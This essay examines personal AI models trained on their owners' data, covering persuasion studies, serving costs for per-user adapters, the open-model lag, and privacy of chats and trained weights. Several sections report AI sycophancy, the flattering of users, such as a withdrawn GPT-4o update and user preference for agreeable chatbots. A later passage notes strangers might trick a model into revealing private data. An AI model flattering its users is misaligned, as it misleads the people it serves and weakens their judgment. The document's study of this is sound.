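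AI can also weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the evidence each of them had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The chatbot tailored its arguments to each person, so a model can adapt to someone without agreeing with them.

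Other researchers have used chatbots to change how people see their political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes asking a chatbot about immigration while it played a typical opponent. A comparison group argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. The researchers measured the gap between how warmly 1,983 Americans felt towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to one from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap by 5.3 points. Talking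 to one from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side.

The participants' own positions did not change, and most of the effects had disappeared after a month. A personal model could repeat such conversations every week, and Gwern expects one to be able to emulate both its owner and other people. But Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to surprise, and an owner who had asked for an agreeable opponent might not be surprised by one.

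### Building a model that questions its owner

An owner could train a model to object. *Five Practices for Cognitive Augmentation* describes one person's months of experiments with "engineering disagreement". The AI first interviews its owner about their values, asking when they gave something up for each value and what would make them abandon it. In later prompts, the owner tells the AI to attack a draft as a cynic would, or to search years of journals for questions the owner keeps avoiding. The essay also proposes using local adapters to model the owner's history.

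A model with access to ten years of its owner's writing could point out that they now defend a policy they once called cruel, which a stranger could not do. That writing would be less useful for correcting a factual error the owner has never questioned, because the correction has to come from the base model or outside documents. *Five Practices for Cognitive Augmentation* also warns that a model trained to disagree may produce criticisms that sound devastating but prove weak when examined. Scoring the objections against later events would help identify the weak ones for sales forecasts, but not for most moral questions.

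Gwern proposes several safeguards against a model that merely repeats its owner. He would keep a permanent log of every interaction, so the owner could retrain the model from the original records. He would let the model talk to itself to find its habits, then write better replies for it to learn from. He would also train several versions, so disagreement among them could show where the model was unsure. None of these would catch an error that runs through all of the owner's data, since every version would learn it.

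His measures of success would also reward a model for agreeing with its owner. He would judge a model partly by how often its owner endorses its answers and how little they edit its drafts. A model that correctly disagreed with its owner would do badly on both.

His principle of self-actualisation could justify a model that criticises its owner, because someone who never meets an objection is unlikely to develop their ideals very far. But his principle of mental sovereignty, which gives the owner "freedom from optimization pressure", allows only criticism that the owner wants. The two principles are compatible as long as the owner has asked for objections. If the owner gets angry and tells the model to stop objecting, mental sovereignty requires it to stop, even if that is when the owner most needs to hear objections.

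Owning a model removes one cause of sycophancy. Gwern says companies have an incentive to "farm you with ads and subscriptions", and he counts time spent with a personal model as a drawback. A company that earns more when people keep chatting has reason to tell them what they like to hear. But companies also have reasons to limit flattery, and a correction to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it was too flattering. If a private model became as flattering, its owner would have to notice and fix the problem alone.

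### Whether owners would keep such a model

Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them when they can choose. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without telling them which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in political conversations, where participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An owner might therefore remove a personal model's objections, sincerely believing that this corrects a bias.

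Still, 45% of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose one of the other two AIs, after only three exchanges with each. In the three-week trial, people with the challenging AI were not significantly more likely to drop out. That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers paid them to continue and did not offer them a more agreeable AI instead.

Someone who goes to the trouble of training a personal model may want it to criticise them, as people pay editors and coaches to do. But the owner can change the model's instructions in a minute, whereas firing an editor takes an awkward conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering users a choice of styles will be enough, and expect that preventing the harm will depend mainly on changes to the models themselves. A company can make those changes to a shared model even if most users would rather it didn't, but the owner of a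 personal model would have to make them voluntarily or give someone else the power to do so.

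## Cost, capability and who could have a personal model

Personal models can't preserve differences in how people think across a whole society if few people can afford one. An owner who wants a model that argues back has to pay for it. A shared model costs each user little because many people use the same weights at once. Giving each person their own weights loses some of that saving, depending on how many of the weights differ between people.

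### Why sharing is cheap

To produce a token, a machine reads the model's weights from memory and multiplies by them. It reads them again for the next token, because each token depends on the one before. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as limited more by memory than by computation.

Suppose a model's weights take up 30 gigabytes and the machine reads 300 gigabytes a second. It can read all the weights ten times a second, so one user gets at most 10 tokens a second. But once the machine has read a weight, it can apply it to other people's conversations too. If 50 people use the model at once, each can still get 10 tokens a second, and the machine produces 500. N people can together get up to

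N × reading speed / size of the weights

tokens a second, until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. If each weight takes two bytes, 30 gigabytes holds 15 billion weights. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes 30 billion operations. A machine that does 30 trillion operations a second can't produce more than 1,000 tokens a second, which it would reach with 100 users. It may run out of memory before that, because each conversation needs some space of its own.

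Someone with the same machine at home pays for all that reading speed but usually uses it for only one conversation. Gwern wants a guardian angel to work day and night, overseeing a pyramid of agents. This would make fuller use of the machine, because one person's 50 agents can share each reading of that person's model weights, just as 50 strangers can share each reading of a common model's weights. Batching therefore gives the cloud less of an advantage over an owner with enough work for 50 agents, though most people don't have that much.

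### Many adapters on one base

geohot expects home machines to win if each user's model learns separately, because a host would then need "entirely different compute" for each user. That would be true if all the weights differed. To give 50 people one token each, the machine in the example would have to read 50 separate models, or 1,500 gigabytes. It would produce 10 tokens a second in all, no more than it could for one person.

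Adapters avoid most of this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that a host can still multiply everybody's text by the shared weights in one batch and compute only the small personal corrections separately. If each person's adapter is 0.8% the size of the base model, 50 adapters add 12 gigabytes to the shared 30. The table shows the maximum output 50 people could get from the machine, counting only the time it spends reading weights.

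| What differs between users | Gigabytes read per round of tokens | Tokens a second for all 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 500 |
| An adapter of 0.8% | 42 | 357 |
| A tenth of the weights | 177 | 85 |
| Half of the weights | 765 | 20 |
| All the weights | 1,500 | 10 |

Geohot's argument works only if about half the weights have to differ. Learning from one user doesn't by itself require that, because a host can keep updating an adapter. But an owner who generated the billions of tokens Gwern expects might have more data than an adapter can absorb.

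Even if all the weights differed between people's models, a host could run the models in turn on one machine. A home machine used for two hours a day is idle for the other 22, while a host could use the same machine to serve twelve such people. In favor of home machines, geohot says that consumer graphics chips are still the cheapest hardware for running models.

Tests on real hardware support the case for adapters. Sheng and colleagues ran a Llama model with seven billion weights on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The system answered 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. It kept the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and moved them to the chip only when needed. When the researchers instead merged each adapter into its own full copy of the model, five copies answered 2.04 requests a second, and a hundred did not fit in memory.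 *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which one A100 served 25 tuned models to thousands of users.

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from more recent measurements. The tests ran a seven-billion-weight model on a newer Nvidia chip, using vLLM, a popular program for serving models, to answer 256 requests at once. Raising the number of adapters from 8 to 128 increased the time needed to generate one token for each of the 256 requests from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds. At the slower speed, the chip still produced 3,200 tokens a second, or 12.5 for each request.

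Much of the slowdown was wasteful, because the program set aside enough work for all 256 requests for every adapter, even if only two requests used it. Matching the work to the requests made the system about 2.4 times as fast. Li and colleagues raised this to as much as 3.02 times by switching off an adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. Accuracy on questions about mathematics, databases, medicine and science fell by an average of 1.82 percentage points.

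That second saving is a poor fit for a personal model. If an answer started in the owner's way of thinking and ended in the base model's, it would bring back some of the sameness the owner had paid to avoid, and a test that checks only whether answers are correct wouldn't detect this.

Personal models would also be harder to serve than the adapters in these experiments. The experiments had 256 requests for 128 adapters, so each adapter handled two requests on average. With personal models, nearly every request would need its own adapter. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way of assigning adapters to servers that needs up to 50% fewer chips than Sheng and colleagues' system. But it works partly by giving very popular adapters their own servers, which is unlikely to help with personal adapters because each has only one user.

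Making adapters more alike also reduces the cost of serving them. *Compress then Serve* (2024) rewrites more than a thousand adapters as different mixtures of the same components, which lets a host serve them at 80% of the speed of the base model alone. Like Sui and colleagues' shared components, this method may lose what is most unusual about a person.

These results suggest that giving each person an adapter would raise a host's cost per answer by between a few per cent and a factor of two or three. That is a real expense, but far less than the fiftyfold loss in the bottom row of the table.

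### Models that never stop learning

A model that learns while in use costs more to run. Producing text takes a forward pass through the weights. Learning from it also takes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and needs about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Gwern therefore estimates that such a model costs more than three times as much as an ordinary one. He thinks the figure is probably higher, because batching is difficult when the weights change after every token. Replaying general text so that the model doesn't forget it might add only 5%.

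He proposes training several versions for each owner, which would cost even more. He estimates that three versions would cost more than six times the normal amount, though three models at three times the normal cost each would come to nine times. He expects to recover some of this because models that learn during use can be smaller and need shorter prompts.

Gwern adds that better methods cut the cost of a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, by 2028 a personal model that now costs nine times as much as a frozen one would cost about what the frozen one does today. Shared models benefit from the same improvements, so the personal model would still cost nine times as much as a frozen one, but the gap would matter less because both would be cheaper.

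His design budget is more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and he complains about programmers who are shocked by anything above $100. That budget might pay for a separate chip for each owner. He would sell first to people such as chief executives and researchers, then offer cheaper versions to everyone else.

A more modest personal model could learn overnight. If a florist writes 5,000 tokens of messages in a day, training on them once takes about as much computing as generating 15,000 tokens of answers, and training on them ten times takes about as much as generating 150,000. The large costs come from updating the weights on everything the model reads and writes, and from running several models. Gwern says this kind of learning seems to tolerate approximations, so a nightly update might keep much of the benefit.

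### Buying a machine or renting a model

*Mein ChatGPT-Ersatz für die ganze Familie* (Eggers, 2026) describes how a German data journalist replaced ChatGPT at home with several open-weight models, which he runs for his family on a small computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The AI boom has pushed up memory prices, and the machine now costs over €4,000, double its earlier price.

*Selfhosting my AI chats* (Else, 2026) describes a cheaper arrangement. Else keeps the chat program on a home server but rents the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at €0.180 per million input tokens and €0.539 per million output tokens. At that price, €4,000 buys about 7.4 billion output tokens. A machine producing 10 tokens a second continuously would need more than 23 years to generate that many, and its electricity would cost extra.

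Someone who sent the rented model 100,000 tokens a day and got 20,000 back would pay about €10.50 a year. The calculation changes for an owner who wants to use agents as much as Gwern does. If a €4,000 machine could produce 500 tokens a second for those agents around the clock, it would reach 7.4 billion tokens in under six months.

Individually owned and shared models can differ in capability and speed. Eggers runs his strongest model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in a version compressed from 16 bits per weight to 3 so that it fits into memory. He thinks it is about as capable as a commercial chatbot from a year and a half ago. It answers much more slowly than a commercial chatbot, mainly because of the wait before the first word.

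He still rents models for some jobs. He uses a DeepSeek model for programming and very long documents, and a model from the French company Mistral for work that needs a journalist's feel for language. His use of the Mistral model is awkward for advocates of personal models, because a feel for language is one of the things they most want a model to learn from its owner.

Neither Eggers nor Else has trained a model on personal data, so these prices leave out the cost of tuning. The extra money gives Eggers control, since no company can withdraw the models on his machine. He has instructed the model on his youngest child's account to help her find answers herself and never to supply them. That instruction is in the prompt, so it would also work with a rented model.

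### How far behind an owner would be

A personal model can only be as good as the open-weight model its owner starts from, plus whatever tuning adds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

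The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures are close to Raffel's six months.

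Such measurements depend heavily on the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, revised its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or hidden answers. The revision widened the gap between open and closed models from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best model the firm counted as open, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46.

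That gap understates how far behind owners were, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that the best models people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

One explanation is that open models had looked better than they were because their developers could train for the public questions. But the revised index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the hidden questions may not be the only reason. Open models don't trail on every test. Yang reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on a new test in which the maintainers of real software decide whether they would accept a model's changes, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

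Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are generally more reliable than open ones with similar scores. According to the article, this will matter most when one person keeps bringing new problems, such as a professional using a model as an assistant. A personal model would have to do this kind of work, so its owner might notice the gap more than a company that tunes a model for one repetitive job.

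Owners who want to run their models at home also need enough memory to store them. Inkling uses only a small share of its 975 billion weights for each token, so the computer has less data to read, but it still has to store all the weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 490 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of Eggers's computer. In July, Thinking Machines promised a smaller version with 276 billion weights, according to Willison. Compressed to 3 bits each, those weights would need about 104 gigabytes, but Eggers can give his models only 96. The largest open models need even more memory. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights.

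But smaller models have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that would fit on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score rose from 10 to 47 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. The leading closed model scored 60 at about that time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. Eggers's estimate of a year and a half, though only one person's impression, is consistent with a longer lag.

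An owner can also use both kinds of model. In Eggers's house, a small model routes each question to one of the others. A personal model could pass difficult questions to a leading shared model in the same way. This would make up for much of the lag, but it would send the hardest problems, where an unusual approach might be most useful, to the models everyone else uses.

### Who pays for the base model

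Somebody has to train the base model and then give it away. Thinking Machines does this with Inkling to sell Tinker, its service for tuning models. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reports that the company earns its revenue from Tinker and isn't trying to make money from Inkling. Inkling's licence lets anyone use and change the model, and anyone who wants to tune it is a possible Tinker customer.

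So far, the company is aiming this business at firms. Ghaffary names one customer, Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that uses Tinker to improve AI on financial tasks. Axios describes the strategy as a bet that businesses care more about having a model they can make their own than about having the smartest general model. The bet is expensive, and the company raised $2 billion before it had released any product.

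Tinker's revenue may or may not cover the cost of future base models, and the company could keep those models closed. Axios notes that releasing Inkling openly doesn't commit the company to doing the same with its next model. Murati has faced this choice before, at OpenAI in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

Most of the best open models come from China. In April 2026, the top three came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). GLM-5.3, one of the two strongest in October's revised index, is also Chinese, from Z.ai. Ghaffary reports that Meta, once a leader in open models, has shifted towards models it can charge for, and that OpenAI's products remain mostly closed despite two open releases in 2025. Willison mentions Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron as other American open models.

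Interconnects expected the Chinese companies to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. If they stopped releasing weights, people could keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those models would become increasingly outdated. An owner who was six months behind when the releases stopped would be eighteen months behind a year later.

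Dependence on a few developers also limits variety. If nearly all owners started from DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM, whatever their adapters left unchanged would come in only three versions, similar to the choice between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Who would have one

Shared models have far more users than personal ones. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world's population. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added, and each company serves more than one model. Even so, the figures suggest that decisions at two companies affect the advice that more than a billion people receive.

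Giving each of OpenAI's users a computer like Eggers's would cost about €4.8 trillion. Giving each a hosted adapter would be far easier. At 35 megabytes each, the size Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, 1.2 billion adapters would take up 42 petabytes, which a large cloud company could store. A model hosted by a company is therefore the only kind of personal model that nearly everyone could have soon, but it gives its owner the least control.

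If personal models stay expensive, they will do little to preserve the average difference between people. In Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical example, a shared assistant left 36% of the original variance and a fully personalised one left all of it. If geohot is right that 90% of people will choose the cloud, and the other 10% have fully personalised assistants but are otherwise typical, the population would keep about 42%.

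A minority of owners could contribute more when a group needs only one person to have the right idea. In a town of 5,000, a tenth of the people would own 500 models. In the earlier example of the puzzling disease, 500 models were enough for a 99% chance that at least one would suggest the cause. But that calculation was for independent models. If the owners were all executives, programmers and researchers, their models would have many of the same gaps and would lack what bus drivers and care workers know.

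Those workers face other obstacles besides money. Eggers could set up his computer because he knows how to choose, compress and connect several models. His family benefited without learning any of this, which suggests that one skilled person can set up models for a few others. But unless he trains an adapter for each family member, they still share the same weights.

Larger groups could do the same. At the speed Sheng and colleagues measured, one A100 chip could serve 2,000 people, each with their own adapter, and answer about 330 requests a day from each person if the requests arrived evenly. A trade union or a public library could afford that. Sheng and colleagues tested a small model from 2023, and a better one would serve fewer people per chip. The members would also have to trust whoever ran the system.

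Open models can also make people who don't own a model less dependent on large companies. Else stopped paying for a chat subscription because rented open models had become so good and cheap. In July 2026, Tunguz calculated that a typical leading open model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest cost about 90% less. OpenAI and Google therefore have a reason to keep prices down and treat users well, because they could lose customers. But Else rents DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the same weights as every other customer, so this competition spreads power without making anyone's model more personal.

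Whether personal models would widen inequality depends on how much better they are than shared models. If a $1,000-a-month model made its owner a hundred times more productive, as Gwern hopes, the first people able to afford one would get far ahead before cheaper versions arrived. If it were only a somewhat more faithful assistant built on an older base model, a student using a leading shared model might lose little by going without. The evidence so far is closer to the second case, since tuning has produced modest gains on headlines and film tags.

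## Privacy of conversations and of trained weights

Someone who wonders whether their religion is false, or whether an extreme political movement has a point, may not want anyone to know they asked. If they expect somebody to read the question, they may never type it, and then no model can help them think it through. Self-censorship would also make a personal model less like its owner, because the model would be trained only on what they were willing to say in public.

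### Whether people hold back when they feel watched

Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored internet use. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports Jon Penney's finding that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their methods then fell by nearly 30%, though the articles remained legal to read. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* gives a lower figure from the same research, a 19.5% fall in average monthly views. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so surveillance may not explain the whole drop.

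In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned each person either a news article that mentioned data tracking or one on the same subject that didn't. For example, one article covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of new abortion bans in American states, and its counterpart covered the bans themselves.

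After reading about tracking, people were less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%. If half would otherwise have felt comfortable searching and half would have answered, those shares would drop to about 47% and 44%.

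These effects are small, but the articles on tracking raised people's sense of being watched by less than a tenth of a point, and they already rated it at about 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore can't show how freely people would explore if they believed nobody was watching. It also gives little sign of lasting harm, since people who happened to receive more of these articles were not consistently less comfortable overall. Festic and colleagues also cite an Austrian experiment with 500 students in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

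Evidence about chatbots is thinner and includes no comparable figure. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account with others, and interviewed 36. Because a co-user might read their chats, some wrote more politely, avoided personal subjects, or opened a separate free account for private questions. One wanted a horoscope but chose not to enter a date of birth. These users worried about relatives, friends and colleagues seeing their chats, rather than the company. A family that runs its own AI at home could have the same problem, because whoever manages the machine can usually read everyone's chats.

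People may also hold back with a model that remembers them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had people talk to a chatbot that promised either to forget them or to get to know them. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people were more comfortable with the chatbot that promised to forget. When it was about hobbies, they were about equally comfortable with both, but more enjoyed talking to the one that promised to get to know them. A personal model is designed to remember, so its owner may need time to trust it even if nobody else can see the conversation.

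Many people hold back little from chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a third of chatbot users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people. DuckDuckGo promotes private search and has an interest in the subject, but *Disclose with Care* (2026) also found, in an experiment with 188 people, that participants revealed too much to a chatbot that interviewed them. Some people may be this open because they don't know that courts or police might be able to subpoena their chats. According to CyberInsider, only 25% of the people DuckDuckGo surveyed knew this. If more people learn it, more may start to censor themselves.

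### What can happen to chats that a company holds

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found that training on users' conversations is the norm among major providers. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that companies can keep chats for up to three years after the user deletes them if the companies' reviewers have seen them. It also reports that in February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on some American accounts, with personalisation on by default.

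In a proposed class action, OpenAI users allege that people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In an earlier privacy case, OpenAI argued that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

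A lawsuit between other parties can also expose chats. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and they wanted its chat records as evidence. In 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep those records, including chats that users had marked for deletion (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the newspaper still wanted the company to keep some data from April to September.

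The publishers also asked to read 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. It later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers, but Judge Sidney Stein ruled in January 2026 that it must hand over all 20 million. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he considered users' privacy protected by the limited number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order covering confidential material in the case.

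In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers later accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling that could settle the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

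Twenty million chats is about one for every sixty of OpenAI's weekly users, so most users probably have none in the first sample. But removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a chat, because someone who mentions their job, town and illness may be easy to recognise. A court could also order someone who runs a model at home to produce chats in their own lawsuit, but it would have no reason to demand them in a copyright dispute between two companies.

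If a company fails, it may try to sell its users' chats. Character.AI, an AI companion service, declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The next month, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December, Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale still needs a court's approval. Character.AI says that users' data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves, a company that adult users didn't choose will hold their data.

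### When the police ask

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some participants feared the government would subpoena their conversations about abortion. It finds no evidence that popular chatbots proactively monitor users on behalf of the authorities, but notes that companies must comply with law enforcement subpoenas for their data.

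The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's home or papers. A judge issues one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of this protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Police can often get such records with a subpoena, which requires less justification than a warrant.

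Courts have limited the third-party doctrine, so Gwern overstates its effect when he says it "destroys all privacy rights" in ordinary American cloud services. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for a week or more of a phone's location history, partly because the records reveal so much about a person's life.

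Years of chats could reveal even more, which is an argument for treating them the same way. But an email company only delivers a message to somebody else, while an AI company's computers process the message and answer it. That makes the AI company more like the bank in *Miller*, which used its customers' information to provide a service. Even if courts require a warrant for chats, a company that can read them will have to hand them over when police get one. Gwern also points out that hackers have obtained user data from Apple and Meta by forging legal requests.

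The third-party doctrine applies only to government searches, so it did not apply to the publishers' demand for ChatGPT logs. Stronger Fourth Amendment protections would not have kept those logs private.

### Training a model inside sealed hardware

The simplest way to keep a company from reading chats is to run the model at home. But if the home model passes hard questions to a rented model, as Eggers's system sometimes does, the company running the rented model receives those questions.

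A trusted execution environment offers similar privacy on somebody else's computer. Workshop Labs built its private training system, Silo, on hardware run by a company called Tinfoil. Tinfoil (2026) describes the parts of such a system, and Biderman and colleagues explain how a user exchanges messages with one. Put together, the process works like this:

1. The developer records a fingerprint of the program in a public log. The fingerprint is a number calculated from the program's contents, so any change to the program changes the number.
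2. The sealed machine starts the program and produces a signed report of what hardware and code it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The owner's software checks that the hardware is genuine and that the fingerprint matches the public log. If either check fails, it refuses to connect.
4. The owner's software and the sealed machine agree on a temporary secret key. The owner uses it to send encrypted training data.
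5. The machine decrypts the data inside the sealed environment and trains an open-weight model on it. It later answers the owner's encrypted questions there.

Tinfoil's operators can't log in to the environment by default, and Workshop Labs designed its system so that its staff can't see customers' data.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the program has a bug that sends data elsewhere, the fingerprint will still match. Tinfoil lets customers keep their code private, in which case outsiders can confirm that the program hasn't changed but can't read what it does. The owner also has to trust their own laptop or phone, where the messages appear unencrypted, and the chipmakers.

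Someone with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the seal. TEE.fail, an attack made public in October 2025, used a device costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from sealed environments on recent Intel and AMD processors. With some of those keys, an attacker could forge an attestation report. Most thieves can't get into a data centre, but its staff can, and sealed hardware is meant to protect data from them too.

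Tinfoil says that the weights customers train with Workshop Labs "never leave" the sealed environment. But a tuned model has to survive a restart, so in practice somebody must store a copy, usually encrypted and outside the environment. If nobody can take the weights out in usable form, they are safer from thieves, but the owner can't move them to another company or a home computer. For a model to be both private and personal, its owner needs a decryption key that the host doesn't have.

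This privacy slows answers only slightly. Biderman and colleagues say that other methods of private computing either reduce the quality of answers or are several orders of magnitude slower. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chip with its sealed mode on and off. For most typical requests, the sealed mode was less than 7% slower. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way into and out of the chip, so the difference nearly disappeared for larger models, which spend more of their time calculating. The test didn't measure how much the sealed mode slows training.

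### What the weights remember

A model trained on private data can reproduce some of it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more text, and that text is more likely to be memorised if it is repeated in the training data.

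Fine-tuned models can leak their training data too, though those trained with adapters, which are small modules added to a model, may leak less. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that adapters, an earlier relative of LoRA, leaked less training text under known attacks. This is reassuring about adapters, but a personal model's data is unusually sensitive, and its owner wants the model to learn as much from it as possible.

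People who want a model to preserve their unusual ideas face a conflict between teaching it those ideas and keeping their data private. Fortier and colleagues had to repeat a strange metaphor five to seven times before a model learned it, and Gwern suggests restating each of an owner's documents in several ways. Repetition that helps the model use an odd theory about bird migration would also help it memorise an account number in the same email. An owner can remove account numbers before training, but removing an unpopular opinion would also remove part of what they wanted the model to learn.

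One technical remedy, differential privacy, limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise during training. In a shared model trained on data from millions of people, it can hide whether any one person's data was included. It suits a personal model less well. It can hide a single email, but it also tends to obscure an idea that appears only once, and it can't hide the owner's general outlook, which the model is meant to learn.

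It is easier to remove private information from a personal model than from a shared one. Gwern notes that it is hard to make a model unlearn something. But an adapter is small, so its owner can delete it, remove the embarrassing messages from the training data and train a new one. A company could hardly retrain a leading shared model to remove one user's messages.

Personal training data also contains other people's private information. Someone who trains a model on ten years of email includes what friends wrote about their marriages and illnesses. Those friends never agreed to this and may not know the model exists. If the owner lets the model answer messages from strangers, one of them might trick it into repeating what a friend wrote. Gwern speculates that a model with a firm sense of whom it represents would resist such tricks, but this is untested.

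### Why a stolen model is worse than a stolen password

Nobody can disable a copied model the way an owner can disable a stolen password by changing it. The owner can train a new model, but the thief can keep questioning the old one for years, with no company to limit the number of questions or notice a suspicious pattern. Copying would also be quick, because an adapter of the size Hu and colleagues reported is smaller than many phone videos, and the thief could download the open base model separately.

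A good personal model would also help a thief deceive or impersonate its owner. The thief could test a thousand fraudulent messages on the model and send the owner the one that worked best on it, or use the model to write to the owner's mother in the owner's style. An employer could use a stolen copy to do the owner's work, which is one reason Raffel wants protection against theft. A political opponent could use it to predict which accusations would hurt the owner most.

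Current adapters probably aren't good enough for most of this, and a thief couldn't easily tell which facts the model remembered and which it invented. But the danger grows as personal models become more faithful to their owners, which is their advocates' goal.

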